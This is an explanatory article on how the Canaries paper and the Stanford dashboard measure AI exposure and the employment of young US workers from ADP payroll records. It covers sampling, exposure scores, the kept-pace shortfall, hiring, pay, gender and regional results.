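Companies change payroll providers for reasons unrelated to how many people they employ. Suppose a home care company with 8,000 aides moves from ADP to Paychex. All 8,000 leave ADP's records but keep the same jobs. If the sample included every firm ADP served each month, home health care employment would appear to fall sharply, and the difference between that occupation and software development would appear to shrink. With a balanced panel, the researchers leave the company out of every month, so its departure does not affect the trend.

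The drawback is that the balanced panel includes only firms that stayed in business throughout the period. A firm that went bankrupt in 2024 is missing from the earlier years too, so the panel omits the jobs lost when it closed. A firm founded in 2023 is also missing, along with everyone it hired. Firms that stay in business for years are likely to grow faster than average, and the totals are consistent with this. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in the balanced panel grew by 6.3 percent, while official employment grew by 2.8 percent in the private sector and 3.1 percent with government jobs included.

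Survival is probably not the only reason for the difference. ADP Research's *Jobs and data* describes the company's clients as a self-selecting group that tends to grow faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a similar 2018 finding by Tomaz Cajner and other Federal Reserve economists, based on ADP's records. ADP uses the QCEW to correct for this tendency in the NER, but the Canaries figures have no such correction.

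Total employment is even harder to interpret in the unbalanced sample, which includes firms that enter or leave. It fell by 3.7 percent over the same period, but official employment was rising, so the fall is not evidence of job losses across the economy. Firms that stayed throughout were growing, so the sample most likely shrank because the firms that left had more workers in total than the firms that joined. The unbalanced series also varies more from month to month.

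Neither total is a good guide to US employment, and the researchers instead compare groups of workers within the same sample. If the survival of firms raises growth by a similar proportion in exposed and less-exposed occupations, comparing them is still sound even though both growth rates are too high.

That condition would fail if young software developers were finding fewer jobs at long-established companies and more at start-ups, because the balanced panel would include the decline but not the increase. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the unbalanced sample. They again found that employment diverged between more- and less-exposed occupations among workers aged 22 to 25, with much smaller differences at older ages. This makes it unlikely that fixing the set of firms created the pattern. The result is weaker evidence about start-ups, because a new company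 enters the unbalanced sample only if it chooses ADP to run its payroll.

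## How AI exposure is assigned and the employment figures calculated

ADP's records contain nothing about AI, so the researchers take exposure ratings from outside sources and match them to the payroll records by each worker's occupation code.

### From a job title to an exposure quintile

For example, "search engine optimization specialist" is one of ADP's 7,514 job titles, and its occupation code comes from the 2010 edition of the Standard Occupational Classification. The exposure ratings use longer codes based on the 2018 edition, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues shorten those codes and convert them to the 2010 edition with a BLS table. The title most likely falls under market research analysts and marketing specialists, a group that includes search marketing strategists. That occupation is in the most exposed quintile, so everyone with the title counts as highly exposed, regardless of the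 work they actually do.

There are about ten job titles for every occupation, and some matches are bound to be wrong. The researchers list the largest occupations in each quintile by ADP employment in October 2022, and some of the rankings are hard to believe. Taxi drivers and chauffeurs rank ahead of registered nurses, shoe and leather workers ahead of plumbers, and chief executives ahead of customer service representatives. Nationally, the second occupation in each pair is far larger. ADP's matching probably puts some other jobs under the first occupation's code.

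A wrong occupation code doesn't affect the comparison if the right occupation is in the same quintile. Errors that move workers between quintiles at random make the groups more alike, which would shrink the measured gap. The surplus of chief executives should hardly affect the figures for early-career workers, since few of them have job titles that could be mistaken for chief executive.

The conversion between editions can also move an entire occupation. In the November 2025 version of the Canaries paper, production supervisors were in the third quintile. The researchers later improved the conversion, and the lists in the August 2026 revision put these supervisors in the fourth, although one chart caption still has them in the third. The paper's headline figure compares the top two quintiles with the bottom three, so this large occupation seems to have switched sides. (It matters less for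 the young, who seldom supervise a production line.)

### The beta score

The main exposure ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. They started from the task descriptions in O*NET and asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality. Each task gets one of three labels:

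- E1, if the model alone could do this
- E2, if it would take additional software built around the model
- E0, if neither would be enough

An occupation's beta score is then

β = (share of tasks labeled E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks labeled E2)

The half weight accounts for the cost and delay of building the additional software. Eloundou and colleagues collected labels from people and from GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. The Canaries paper uses the GPT-4 labels.

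Suppose an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for 12 of them, and with additional software it could do the same for another 6, but not for the last 2. The score is 12/20 + 0.5 × 6/20, or 0.75. This doesn't mean that AI can do three-quarters of the job, or that three-quarters of the workers are at risk. A task counts the same whether AI would replace the person doing it or just make that person faster.

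### Use, progress and demand

Beta is a judgment about what is technically possible, so it doesn't measure who uses AI. If only some employers in an exposed occupation have adopted AI, the occupation's average combines them with employers that have not, which makes any effect among the adopters look smaller.

The labels also date from 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's success rate on one benchmark of software engineering problems rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Much of the additional software that was hypothetical in 2023 now exists, so the half weight on E2 tasks looks increasingly out of date.

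Changing that weight could change how occupations rank. An occupation with 6 tasks labeled E1 and 14 labeled E2 has a beta of 0.65, lower than the 0.75 of the occupation above. If E2 tasks counted in full, it would score 1.0 and the occupation above would score 0.9.

However, it makes sense to keep the old labels because they predate most of the employment changes that the dashboard tracks, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the results. Also, if the lab re-rated occupations every few months, a group's employment could change just because occupations moved in or out of it.

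Beta also does not account for changes in demand, so a high score is not a forecast of job losses. If AI lets a bookkeeper serve twice as many clients, the price of bookkeeping may fall. Employers will then need more bookkeepers if clients buy three times as much bookkeeping, but fewer if clients buy only slightly more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that its exposure measures leave out this response, and it plans to try alternatives.

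The results don't depend heavily on this score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five others, including one derived from conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. With those five, employment of early-career workers in the most exposed quintile had fallen 10 to 13 percent since November 2022, compared with 12 percent under beta. All six scores could still have the same flaw, because they tend to rate office work as exposed and manual work as unexposed.

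### Quintiles of occupations

To form the exposure quintiles, the lab ranks just over 730 occupations by beta and divides the list into five equal parts of about 146 occupations each. It weights all occupations equally in this step, so an occupation with 50 workers counts as much as one with 100,000.

The groups therefore contain very different numbers of people. These were their shares of employment in the dashboard's launch sample in November 2022:

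| Exposure quintile | Share of occupations | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|
| First (least exposed) | 20% | 6.4% |
| Second | 20% | 13.7% |
| Third | 20% | 13.9% |
| Fourth | 20% | 27.7% |
| Fifth (most exposed) | 20% | 38.3% |

In a sample of 4.6 million workers, about 290,000 are in the least exposed quintile of occupations and nearly 1.8 million are in the most exposed. The quintiles differ in size partly because the classification has separate codes for many small manual trades, such as glaziers and riggers, while a few large codes cover much of office work. ADP's sample also overrepresents exposed occupations. Because the fifth quintile has almost two-fifths of the workers, it is wrong to describe it as "the most exposed fifth of workers".

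The least exposed quintile becomes very small once the lab also divides workers by age. Early-career workers made up 7.4 percent of the sample in November 2022, or about 340,000 people. If 6.4 percent of them were in the least exposed quintile, the group would have about 22,000 people. The true number is probably higher, because young workers are less concentrated in exposed occupations than older ones, but a few large employers could still noticeably change the group's employment figures. This is a reason to prefer comparisons that pool the three least exposed quintiles.

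The quintiles are relative, so there will always be a most exposed fifth of occupations, however much or little AI can do. Two occupations with almost identical scores can fall into different quintiles.

### Exposure measured from conversations with Claude

The researchers base their measure of actual use on the Anthropic Economic Index, which the AI company Anthropic compiles from conversations with its model Claude. Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025). They matched several million conversations to O*NET tasks, then added up the tasks to find how much of Claude's use relates to each occupation. The Canaries researchers divide this by the number of people employed in the occupation, so that large occupations don't look like heavy users just because of their size.

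Claude also sorts the conversations by how the person works with it. Two patterns count as automation:

- directive use, in which someone hands over a complete task, such as formatting a document
- feedback loops, in which someone keeps passing results back to the model, such as the error messages from a program that it is trying to fix

Three patterns count as complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation:

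- task iteration, in which the person and the model refine something together, such as a marketing plan
- learning, in which the person asks for an explanation
- validation, in which the person does the work and asks the model to check it

Claude can also answer "none of the above" and is told to do so liberally. An occupation's automation share is the percentage of its conversations classified as automation, and its complementary share is calculated the same way. The researchers use these shares to test whether young workers' employment has fallen mainly where people hand tasks over to AI.

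The labels describe how a conversation goes and are only a rough guide to what happens to jobs. If a developer delegates a routine function to Claude and works on a harder problem instead, the conversation is labeled automation, but nobody has lost work. A conversation in which an experienced manager refines a report with Claude is labeled complementary, even if the manager no longer needs a junior analyst as a result.

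Comparing occupations with low and high complementary shares is also partly a comparison of occupations with little Claude use and those with more. The average occupation in the two quintiles with the lowest complementary shares accounts for 0.01 and 0.09 percent of Claude conversations, compared with 0.33 to 0.47 percent in the other three. The researchers found similar results after dropping the occupations with little use.

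Small numbers of conversations can also produce odd rankings. In the March 2025 release of the index, general maintenance and repair workers were among the occupations with the highest complementary shares, alongside chief executives. Many occupations had no automation conversations at all, so the researchers had to merge the bottom two automation quintiles, leaving four groups.

All of this data comes from one company's users. If programmers favor Claude while office clerks use Microsoft's products, the index will understate AI use in clerical work. Users also may not work in the occupation their conversations are counted under, or have a job at all. A student who asks for help with a programming assignment adds to the measured use of AI in software development, and a restaurant owner who asks about a lease adds to the measured use in legal work.

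Unlike beta, the index changes over time. The paper's main results use the March 2025 release, which covers only Claude's consumer app, and the researchers repeat the analysis with three later releases that include business software connected directly to the model. Supervisors of office staff were among the occupations with the highest automation shares in March 2025, but among those with the highest complementary shares in the later releases. The dashboard uses the latest release, so a line on its automation chart could move because an occupation has changed groups. Comparing two versions of that chart therefore requires knowing which release each one uses.

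### The kept-pace shortfall

The paper's headline figure uses beta and two employment indexes for workers aged 22 to 25, both set to 1 in November 2022. One covers the two most exposed quintiles and the other covers the three least exposed. By June 2026, the exposed index had fallen to about 0.89 and the less-exposed index had risen to about 1.10. The kept-pace shortfall is

1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, or 19 percent

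Suppose 1,000 young workers had exposed jobs in November 2022 and 890 do now. If their number had grown as fast as in less-exposed occupations, there would now be 1,100. The shortfall is 210 workers, or 19 percent of 1,100.

The two growth rates, −11 percent and +10 percent, differ by 21 percentage points, which is the same 210 people as a share of the original 1,000. Both 19 percent and 21 percentage points are correct, but swapping their units would make both wrong.

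Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen by about 11 percent. The 19 percent figure is the shortfall relative to less-exposed occupations, where employment grew, and the most serious error is to report it as the fall in exposed employment. If exposed employment had stayed at 1.00 while less-exposed employment rose to 1.10, there would still be a shortfall of 9 percent. The calculation assumes that, without AI, employment in occupations such as software development and accounting would have grown at the same rate as employment in jobs such as nursing assistant and stock clerk.

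### Annual growth rates

The lab's first research note, published with the dashboard, reports growth per year instead. Between November 2022 and April 2026, early-career employment fell by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. To find the total change over those 41 months, the rates have to be compounded:

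- most exposed: 0.962^(41/12) = 0.876, a fall of about 12 percent
- least exposed: 1.020^(41/12) = 1.070, a rise of about 7 percent

Dividing 0.876 by 1.070 gives 0.82, so employment in the most exposed occupations was about 18 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the least exposed. This is close to the paper's 19 percent, but the two figures can't be read as a trend because the launch figures compare only the top and bottom quintiles, end two months earlier and come from the dashboard's own sample of firms.

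An average rate also doesn't show when employment changed. A group that lost 12 percent of its workers in 2023 and none afterwards would have about the same average as one that lost the same share steadily over the whole period.

The lab reissued the research note on August 10, 2026, but the new version still describes a sample that ends in April. All the Canaries figures in the text are the same in both versions, including the growth rates, the 25,000 firms and the share of workers in each quintile. The lab only added the date, updated some references and used the Transformation Tracker's new name.

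### Year-over-year changes

The chart at the top of the dashboard shows a third kind of figure, the change in an employment index over the past 12 months:

year-over-year change = (index this month / index in the same month a year earlier) − 1

If an index falls from 0.95 to 0.90 over a year, the year-over-year change is −5.3 percent, even though the line on the chart drops by 5 points. This percentage is the same whether the lab sets the index to 1 in November 2022 or in another month, because the base value cancels out. Comparing the same month in two years also removes regular seasonal patterns, such as the arrival of new graduates each summer. Comparing November with April or June doesn't do this by itself.

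This figure is the best of the three for judging what has happened recently, but it can easily mislead about the gap. The dashboard's July 2026 release gives both kinds of rate for early-career women and men:

| | Average yearly change since November 2022 | Change in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed quintile | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed quintile | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed quintile | −2.5% | −3.1% |
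| Men, least exposed quintile | +2.7% | +1.1% |

In the most exposed occupations, employment of both women and men fell faster in the past year than on average since 2022. But the gap between the most and least exposed occupations widened more slowly, because growth in the least exposed had weakened even more. Measuring the gap therefore requires the rates for both quintiles. For women, employment in the most exposed quintile fell behind that in the least exposed by about 5.7 percent a year on average (1 − 0.955/1.013), but by only about 1.9 percent in the past year (1 − 0.946/0.964). For men, the figure went from 5.1 to 4.2 percent. The least exposed quintile is small at this age, so one year's change could be partly noise.

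### Why the gap did not grow from 13 to 19 percent

The first version of the Canaries paper, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The November 2025 version reported 16 percent, and the August 2026 revision reported 19 percent. The first two figures measure something different from the third, so the rise from 13 to 19 percent does not by itself show that the gap grew by almost half.

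The 13 and 16 percent figures are regression estimates that compare the most and least exposed quintiles after removing changes that affected all of a firm's young workers equally, such as a hiring freeze. The kept-pace shortfall does not include this adjustment, and it divides the quintiles differently.

| Figure | Data through | Groups compared | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | July 2025 | Fifth quintile with first | Regression within firms |
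| 16% | September 2025 | Fifth quintile with first | Regression within firms |
| 15% | July 2025 | Top two quintiles with bottom three | Kept-pace shortfall |
| 19% | June 2026 | Top two quintiles with bottom three | Kept-pace shortfall |

On the same measure, the rise is from 15 to 19 percent. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the revision, makes the same comparison. The regression estimate, however, has shrunk. With the original rules for selecting firms, the latest data give a decline of only about 5 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

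The two older percentages also seem slightly too high for what they describe. The regressions produced declines of 12 log points and 15 log points, where a log point is a hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithm scale. The corresponding declines in percent are

1 − e^(−0.12) = 11.3 percent and 1 − e^(−0.15) = 13.9 percent

The published figures match the formula for an increase instead, since e^0.12 − 1 is 12.7 percent and e^0.15 − 1 is 16.2 percent. The researchers don't show their conversion, but it looks as if they calculated how far the least exposed group was above the most exposed one and described the result as a decline.

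Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasize the kept-pace shortfall because it requires no modeling choices. It is simpler, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but it still depends on which exposure score is used, where the line between the third and fourth quintiles falls, and how missing occupation codes are handled.

The last of these also affects the comparison over time. The researchers give 15 percent as the shortfall "at the July 2025 data vintage," which suggests they used the data as it stood then, before they began filling in missing codes and improved the conversion between classifications. If so, some of the four-point rise could come from the new processing. Recalculating the July 2025 shortfall with the current method would show how much. Until the researchers publish that figure, it is more certain that the shortfall grew than by how much.

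## What the records have shown about jobs, hiring and pay

The 19 percent shortfall applies only to early-career workers. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed quintile of occupations rose by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6 percent in the whole ADP analysis sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report, as the first of their six findings, that AI has not caused widespread job losses detectable in payroll records.

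The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found a similar pattern in the dashboard's own sample. Through April 2026, growth averaged 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed, or about 4 and 7 percent over the whole period. Neither sample includes jobs lost when a firm closed.

### Age and exposure together

By June 2026, the paper's sample had about 2 percent fewer workers aged 22 to 25 than in November 2022. Every older age group had grown, and the 35-to-40 group had grown the most, by 11 percent.

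This age pattern comes from the more exposed occupations. In the three least exposed quintiles, employment grew by 5 to 16 percent in every age group, and young workers did no worse than older ones. In the two most exposed quintiles, employment fell by 11 percent among 22-to-25-year-olds but grew by about 10 percent among 35-to-49-year-olds. A 24-year-old accountant has the same exposure score as a 45-year-old accountant, so exposure alone doesn't predict which workers' employment will fall.

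Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth in the top and bottom quintiles of occupations by AI exposure, using the firms with unbroken records since 2018. Growth in the most exposed occupations was lower by 18 percentage points for workers aged 22 to 25, 5 points for those aged 26 to 30 and 1 point for those aged 31 to 34. There was no consistent difference for older workers.

The estimate for ages 26 to 30 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero in that panel. In the larger panel that starts in 2021, it is 7 points and statistically significant. According to the paper's summary, experienced workers show no comparable gap. That is right from about age 35, but people in their late twenties probably show a smaller version of the same gap.

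### Four occupations

The dashboard has separate charts for four occupations, two of them in the most exposed quintile. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes large declines in employment for software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for everyone older. Employment of customer service representatives fell in the two youngest groups and grew in the rest. The two jobs otherwise differ in education and pay. Most developers have a degree and earn well, while customer service work seldom requires a degree and pays much less.

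Stock clerks are in the second least exposed quintile, and their employment trends differ little by age. Home health aides, whose work is mostly physical care and personal contact, are in the two least exposed quintiles. Their employment has grown fastest among the youngest workers, the reverse of the usual pattern.

The lab chose these occupations as illustrations, and the full pattern is less uniform. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that early-career employment rose in about 60 percent of the least exposed occupations and still rose in about 30 percent of the most exposed. Software jobs don't drive the overall result, since excluding all computer occupations only narrows the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles in the 2021 panel from 19.3 points to 19.0.

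### How a large decline disappears in the total

In November 2022, about 57 percent of early-career workers were in the two most exposed quintiles and 43 percent were in the other three. The change for the whole age group is the weighted average of the two:

0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × (+10%) = −6.3% + 4.3% = −2.0%

Growth in less-exposed occupations offset about two-thirds of the loss, so a chart of all early-career workers shows an almost flat line.

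The effect on total employment is smaller still, because early-career workers made up only 7.4 percent of the dashboard's sample. Applying the paper's percentages to that sample of 4.6 million workers gives a rough idea of the numbers:

- about 340,000 early-career workers in November 2022
- about 194,000 of them in the two most exposed quintiles
- about 21,000 fewer in those quintiles by June 2026

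A sample of this size would have gained about 290,000 workers over the same period at the paper's overall growth rate of 6.3 percent. If early-career employment in exposed occupations had kept pace with that in less-exposed ones, the sample would have about 41,000 more young workers and would have grown by 7.2 percent instead of 6.3, a difference too small to notice from the total alone.

"No widespread displacement" and "a 19 percent shortfall" can both be true because the shortfall applies to only about one in 24 workers in the sample, while the broader statement describes the sample as a whole.

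### Fewer hires, and no rise in departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare hiring and separation rates for each combination of age group and exposure quintile to find out whether fewer young people joined or more left. Each rate is the number of hires or separations from one January to the next, as a share of the group's headcount in the first January. The data come from the panel that starts in 2018, which allows a comparison with the years before the pandemic.

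Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen across age groups, in exposed and less-exposed occupations alike, a pattern economists call a "low hire, low fire" labor market. Separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed, which by itself would have helped employment in exposed occupations. If employers had been pushing young people out of exposed jobs, separations there should have risen, or fallen less than elsewhere. The difference in employment comes from hiring, where a gap between exposed and less-exposed young workers opened after 2022.

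The researchers found no meaningful change in how many young workers left the group by turning 26 or by moving to another exposure quintile.

Employment in this group is unusually sensitive to hiring because the group spans only four years of age, so about a quarter of its members turn 26 and leave it each year. The 41-to-49 group loses only about a ninth of its members this way. People who turn 22 while already employed replace some of those who leave, but fewer do so in exposed occupations, because many of those jobs require a degree. A general hiring slowdown could therefore hurt young people in exposed occupations most, even if AI had no effect. The researchers acknowledge this, but they found a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the figures for that younger group are more volatile.

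The evidence on separations has some gaps. The separation rate counts all departures, so layoffs could have risen without raising it if fewer people were quitting, which is quite possible with jobs hard to find. The panel also leaves out firms that closed, and closures produce separations without any hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues of unemployment insurance claims in California, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

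An employer that loses fewer people has fewer vacancies to fill, so some of the fall in hiring may reflect the fall in quitting. But this could explain the gap in hiring only if quitting fell further in exposed occupations than in others, and it would not explain the gap in employment.

### Automation and complementary use

The researchers also tested whether the type of AI use matters. For each age group, they ran one regression relating the percentage change in an occupation's employment to its automation share, its complementary share and its overall use of Claude. Including all three matters because they tend to be correlated. The average occupation in the lowest automation group accounts for 0.05 percent of Claude conversations, compared with 0.73 percent in the highest, so in a simple comparison, an effect of heavy use could look like an effect of automation.

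The table gives the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, that goes with an increase of one standard deviation in each measure. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between an occupation and the average. A dagger (†) marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Age | Automation, March 2025 data | Automation, later data | Complementary use, March 2025 data | Complementary use, later data |
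|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8† | −8.4† | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6† | −4.1† | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8† | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4† | +2.4† |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4† |

Among occupations with the same overall use of Claude and the same complementary share, early-career employment grew about 10 percentage points less in those with an automation share one standard deviation higher. For workers over 50, the difference in growth was less than 1 point.

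Complementary use makes no measurable difference for young workers. For workers over 40, it is associated with somewhat faster growth. These gains are much smaller than the losses linked to automation, and the evidence for them is weaker. The automation estimate for early-career workers is more than five times its standard error, while the March 2025 estimate of the gain for ages 41 to 49 is only 2.4 times its standard error. With six age groups, three measures and two sets of data, the researchers estimated 36 coefficients, and one or two would probably be statistically significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The gain for ages 41 to 49 is the same in both sets of data, which is somewhat reassuring.

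Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting employment. The pattern is suggestive, but nobody has checked whether the employers in ADP's data use AI in these ways.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

The August 2026 revision also tests a possible reason why AI would affect young workers more. Language models learn mainly from text, so they may be better at replacing codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, such as accounting rules or programming syntax, and it is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing which client will accept a delay.

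The researchers scored each occupation's codified knowledge using the formal education it requires and O*NET ratings for subjects and activities such as mathematics, law and analyzing data. They scored its tacit knowledge using required experience, on-the-job training and ratings for areas such as mechanical knowledge, resolving conflicts and coaching. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge.

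The result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for the share of workers with a college degree. This is unsurprising, since required education is part of the index, but it means the data can't distinguish a problem with codified knowledge from a bad job market for graduates. The result for tacit knowledge and experienced workers holds after the same adjustment and is more useful, though it is still only a correlation.

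### Little change in base pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in the growth of inflation-adjusted base pay between age groups or exposure quintiles, although pay might be expected to fall too if employers wanted fewer young workers in exposed occupations.

Because slower hiring can raise average pay by itself, the researchers also looked separately at workers who stayed at the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs for both young and older workers. Among new hires, young workers' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure, and older workers' starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. All these differences are small compared with the employment gap of about 20 percentage points.

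Young software developers are a partial exception. Their pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT's release, but the difference had narrowed by the end of the data. The most likely explanation is that firms cut back most on hiring their lowest-paid developers. The researchers also consider that fewer young people may have wanted these jobs, which could both raise pay and reduce hiring.

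Base pay leaves out bonuses, stock, commissions, overtime and tips. Suppose a technology company pays a new developer $130,000 in salary and $50,000 a year in stock. If it halves the stock for the next group of hires, their total pay falls by 14 percent but their base pay doesn't change. Bonuses and stock are largest in highly paid exposed occupations, so the records are least informative in the jobs where employers could most easily hide a pay cut. Employers are also reluctant to reduce salaries and can cut variable pay with less resistance. The finding therefore supports the claim that salaries have not adjusted much, but total pay may have changed.

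The records also can't show what happens to the pay of people who never get an exposed job. If a graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst becomes a cashier, the records show a cashier on normal pay, if they include that person at all. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), which follows graduates by field of study, found that initial earnings fell by 13 percent for those with the most exposed majors, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. So base pay could hold steady within each occupation while young graduates' earnings fell.

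### Women and men

Young women's employment has grown more slowly than young men's in every quintile of AI exposure. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 65 percent of early-career women worked in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations, compared with about 51 percent of early-career men. The lab concludes that the AI-related differences between young women's and young men's employment come mainly from this difference in occupations.

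Its figures also show that most of the gap in employment growth between young women and men has no clear connection to AI exposure. Since November 2022, young women's employment has grown more slowly than young men's by 1.4 percentage points a year in the least exposed quintile, where AI can do very little of the work, and by 2.0 points in the most exposed, only 0.6 points more. Differences in the jobs women and men hold add only about 0.8 points a year to the overall gap, assuming that the fourth quintile has followed the fifth and that the second and third have followed the first.

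Men and women in the same quintile also tend to do different work. In the least exposed quintile, men are more often manual laborers, and women are more often cleaners or health care workers. In the most exposed quintile, men are more likely to have technical jobs such as software development. A comparison within a quintile therefore doesn't show how employers treat men and women in the same job.

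### Regions

Early-career employment in the most exposed quintile has fallen in all four regions of the country, but by very different amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report these changes from November 2022 to June 2026:

- West: −21 percent
- Northeast: −13 percent
- Midwest: −9 percent
- South: −7 percent

The researchers also grouped states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the labor force. The decline was about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use and smallest in those with the lightest. This pattern would fit AI reducing hiring, but the states with the heaviest use probably include many with a lot of technology companies, which had other reasons to hire less. Those companies may also partly explain the regional figures, since the West includes California and Washington.

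### The monthly figures

Early-career employment in the quintile most exposed to AI was still falling further behind the least exposed quintile in July 2026, though more slowly than its average pace since 2022. It had fallen behind by about 5.7 percent a year, based on the average growth rates in the June launch release.

ADP Research's monthly posts give year-over-year changes instead. Richardson's first *Canaries Dashboard* post covered June, and her next covered July.

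| Change from a year earlier | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, high exposure | −4.3% | −3.0% |
| Ages 22–25, least exposed | Flat | Flat |
| Ages 26–30, high exposure | −2.6% | −2.1% |
| Ages 26–30, least exposed | +0.9% | +1.8% |
| All ages, high exposure | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| All ages, least exposed | +0.6% | +1.1% |

Richardson doesn't define "high exposure" in the posts, but it appears to mean the most exposed quintile, because the June figure matches the weighted average of the lab's rates for women and men in that quintile.

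For ages 22 to 25, the least exposed group was flat in both months, so the high-exposure figure is also the amount by which the gap grew over the year. The gap grew by 3 percent over the year to July, less than it grew over the year to June.

The change from −4.3 to −3.0 percent in a single month is also too abrupt to treat as a trend. It means that young employment in these occupations did about 1.4 percent better from June to July in 2026 than over the same period in 2025. Some graduates may have started work later in the summer, or the sample may have changed when the lab moved its five-year window forward.

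Richardson also counts 34 straight months of contraction, from October 2023 through July. This most likely means that employment in each month was lower than a year earlier, so it could still have risen from one month to the next.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the shortfall rose from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, but they changed how they process the data in between, which could have caused some of the increase. The dashboard's June figure suggests that most of the increase was real. If exposed employment fell by 4.3 percent relative to less-exposed employment over the year to June, a shortfall of 19 percent at the end implies about 15 percent at the start (1 − 0.81/0.957). The match is rough because the dashboard uses different firms and compares only the top and bottom quintiles.

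Over the year to July, employment of 26-to-30-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed jobs by about 3.8 percent, a wider gap than among 22-to-25-year-olds. One explanation is that the people whom firms didn't hire in 2023 are getting older. A 24-year-old who failed to get a programming job that year would now be 27 and missing from the programmers employed in the older group. If so, the gap should keep moving into older age groups even if entry-level hiring recovers. Two months of data are too few to confirm this, but readers who watch only the youngest group could miss it.

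Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has almost stopped growing. It grew by an average of 1.1 percent a year from November 2022 to April 2026, but its year-over-year change was close to zero in both months. Nearly all of the 4 percent growth since 2022 therefore came before the summer of 2025. Growth in the least exposed occupations slowed by about as much, so the gap between them stayed near 1 percentage point. This looks more like a general slowdown than the start of widespread displacement.

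The October version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard was still the newest in early December 2026. In it, the lab says employment declines among early-career workers in exposed occupations are deepening, but it quotes the same growth rates as in the July release. Readers have to download the data behind the charts to see whether July's smaller decline continued into the autumn.

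## Workers, firms and facts missing from the data

The employment gaps in the Canaries paper and on the dashboard are measured at firms that have stayed with ADP for about five years or more. They are not figures for all of ADP's clients, a much larger group, or for the whole country, which is far larger still.

| Population | Approximate size | Adjusted to match the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a job in the United States | 160 million | Not applicable |
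| Employees paid through ADP | 26 million | Yes, in the NER |
| Canaries samples | 3.5 to 5 million | No |

### What ADP's claim to be representative covers

Near the beginning of his October 2025 note on this question, Brynjolfsson writes that ADP data "is representative of the U.S. workforce." In the conclusion, he makes the narrower claim that the NER is representative overall after ADP has reweighted the raw records. He describes ADP's clients as a "convenience sample," meaning a group that researchers study because they have access to it, rather than one they picked at random.

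To reweight the records, ADP sorts employment into cells by industry, state and employer size, then gives each cell the weight it has in the QCEW. The effect is easiest to see with size alone. Employers with fewer than 50 people have 32.4 percent of the workers in ADP's data but 43.9 percent in the QCEW, so the weights would be

- smaller employers: 43.9 / 32.4 = 1.35
- all others: 56.1 / 67.6 = 0.83

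If smaller employers grew by 2 percent and the others didn't grow, the raw records would show growth of 0.65 percent and the weighted records would show 0.88 percent.

ADP's clients grow faster than other companies, and weighting doesn't correct for this. Brynjolfsson links the faster growth to profitability, since companies that outsource their payroll are likely to be more profitable. In *Bias in data*, Tim Decker, the lead architect of the NER, compares the problem to estimating the average height of a college's students by measuring only those who visit the gym. Each measurement is accurate, but the basketball team may be overrepresented. Decker's chart of manufacturing from 2010 to 2023 shows employment growing far more at ADP's clients than in the QCEW, even though it excludes changes caused by clients joining or leaving.

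ADP corrects for this with a straight-line formula:

corrected employment = m × (employment in ADP's records) + b

It chooses m and b separately for each calendar year so that the result follows the QCEW as closely as possible, because the bias changes over time. When Tim Decker fitted a line to 2010–2019 only, the line did substantially worse for 2020–2023. An analyst therefore can't correct today's Canaries figures by subtracting an old estimate of how much faster ADP's clients grow.

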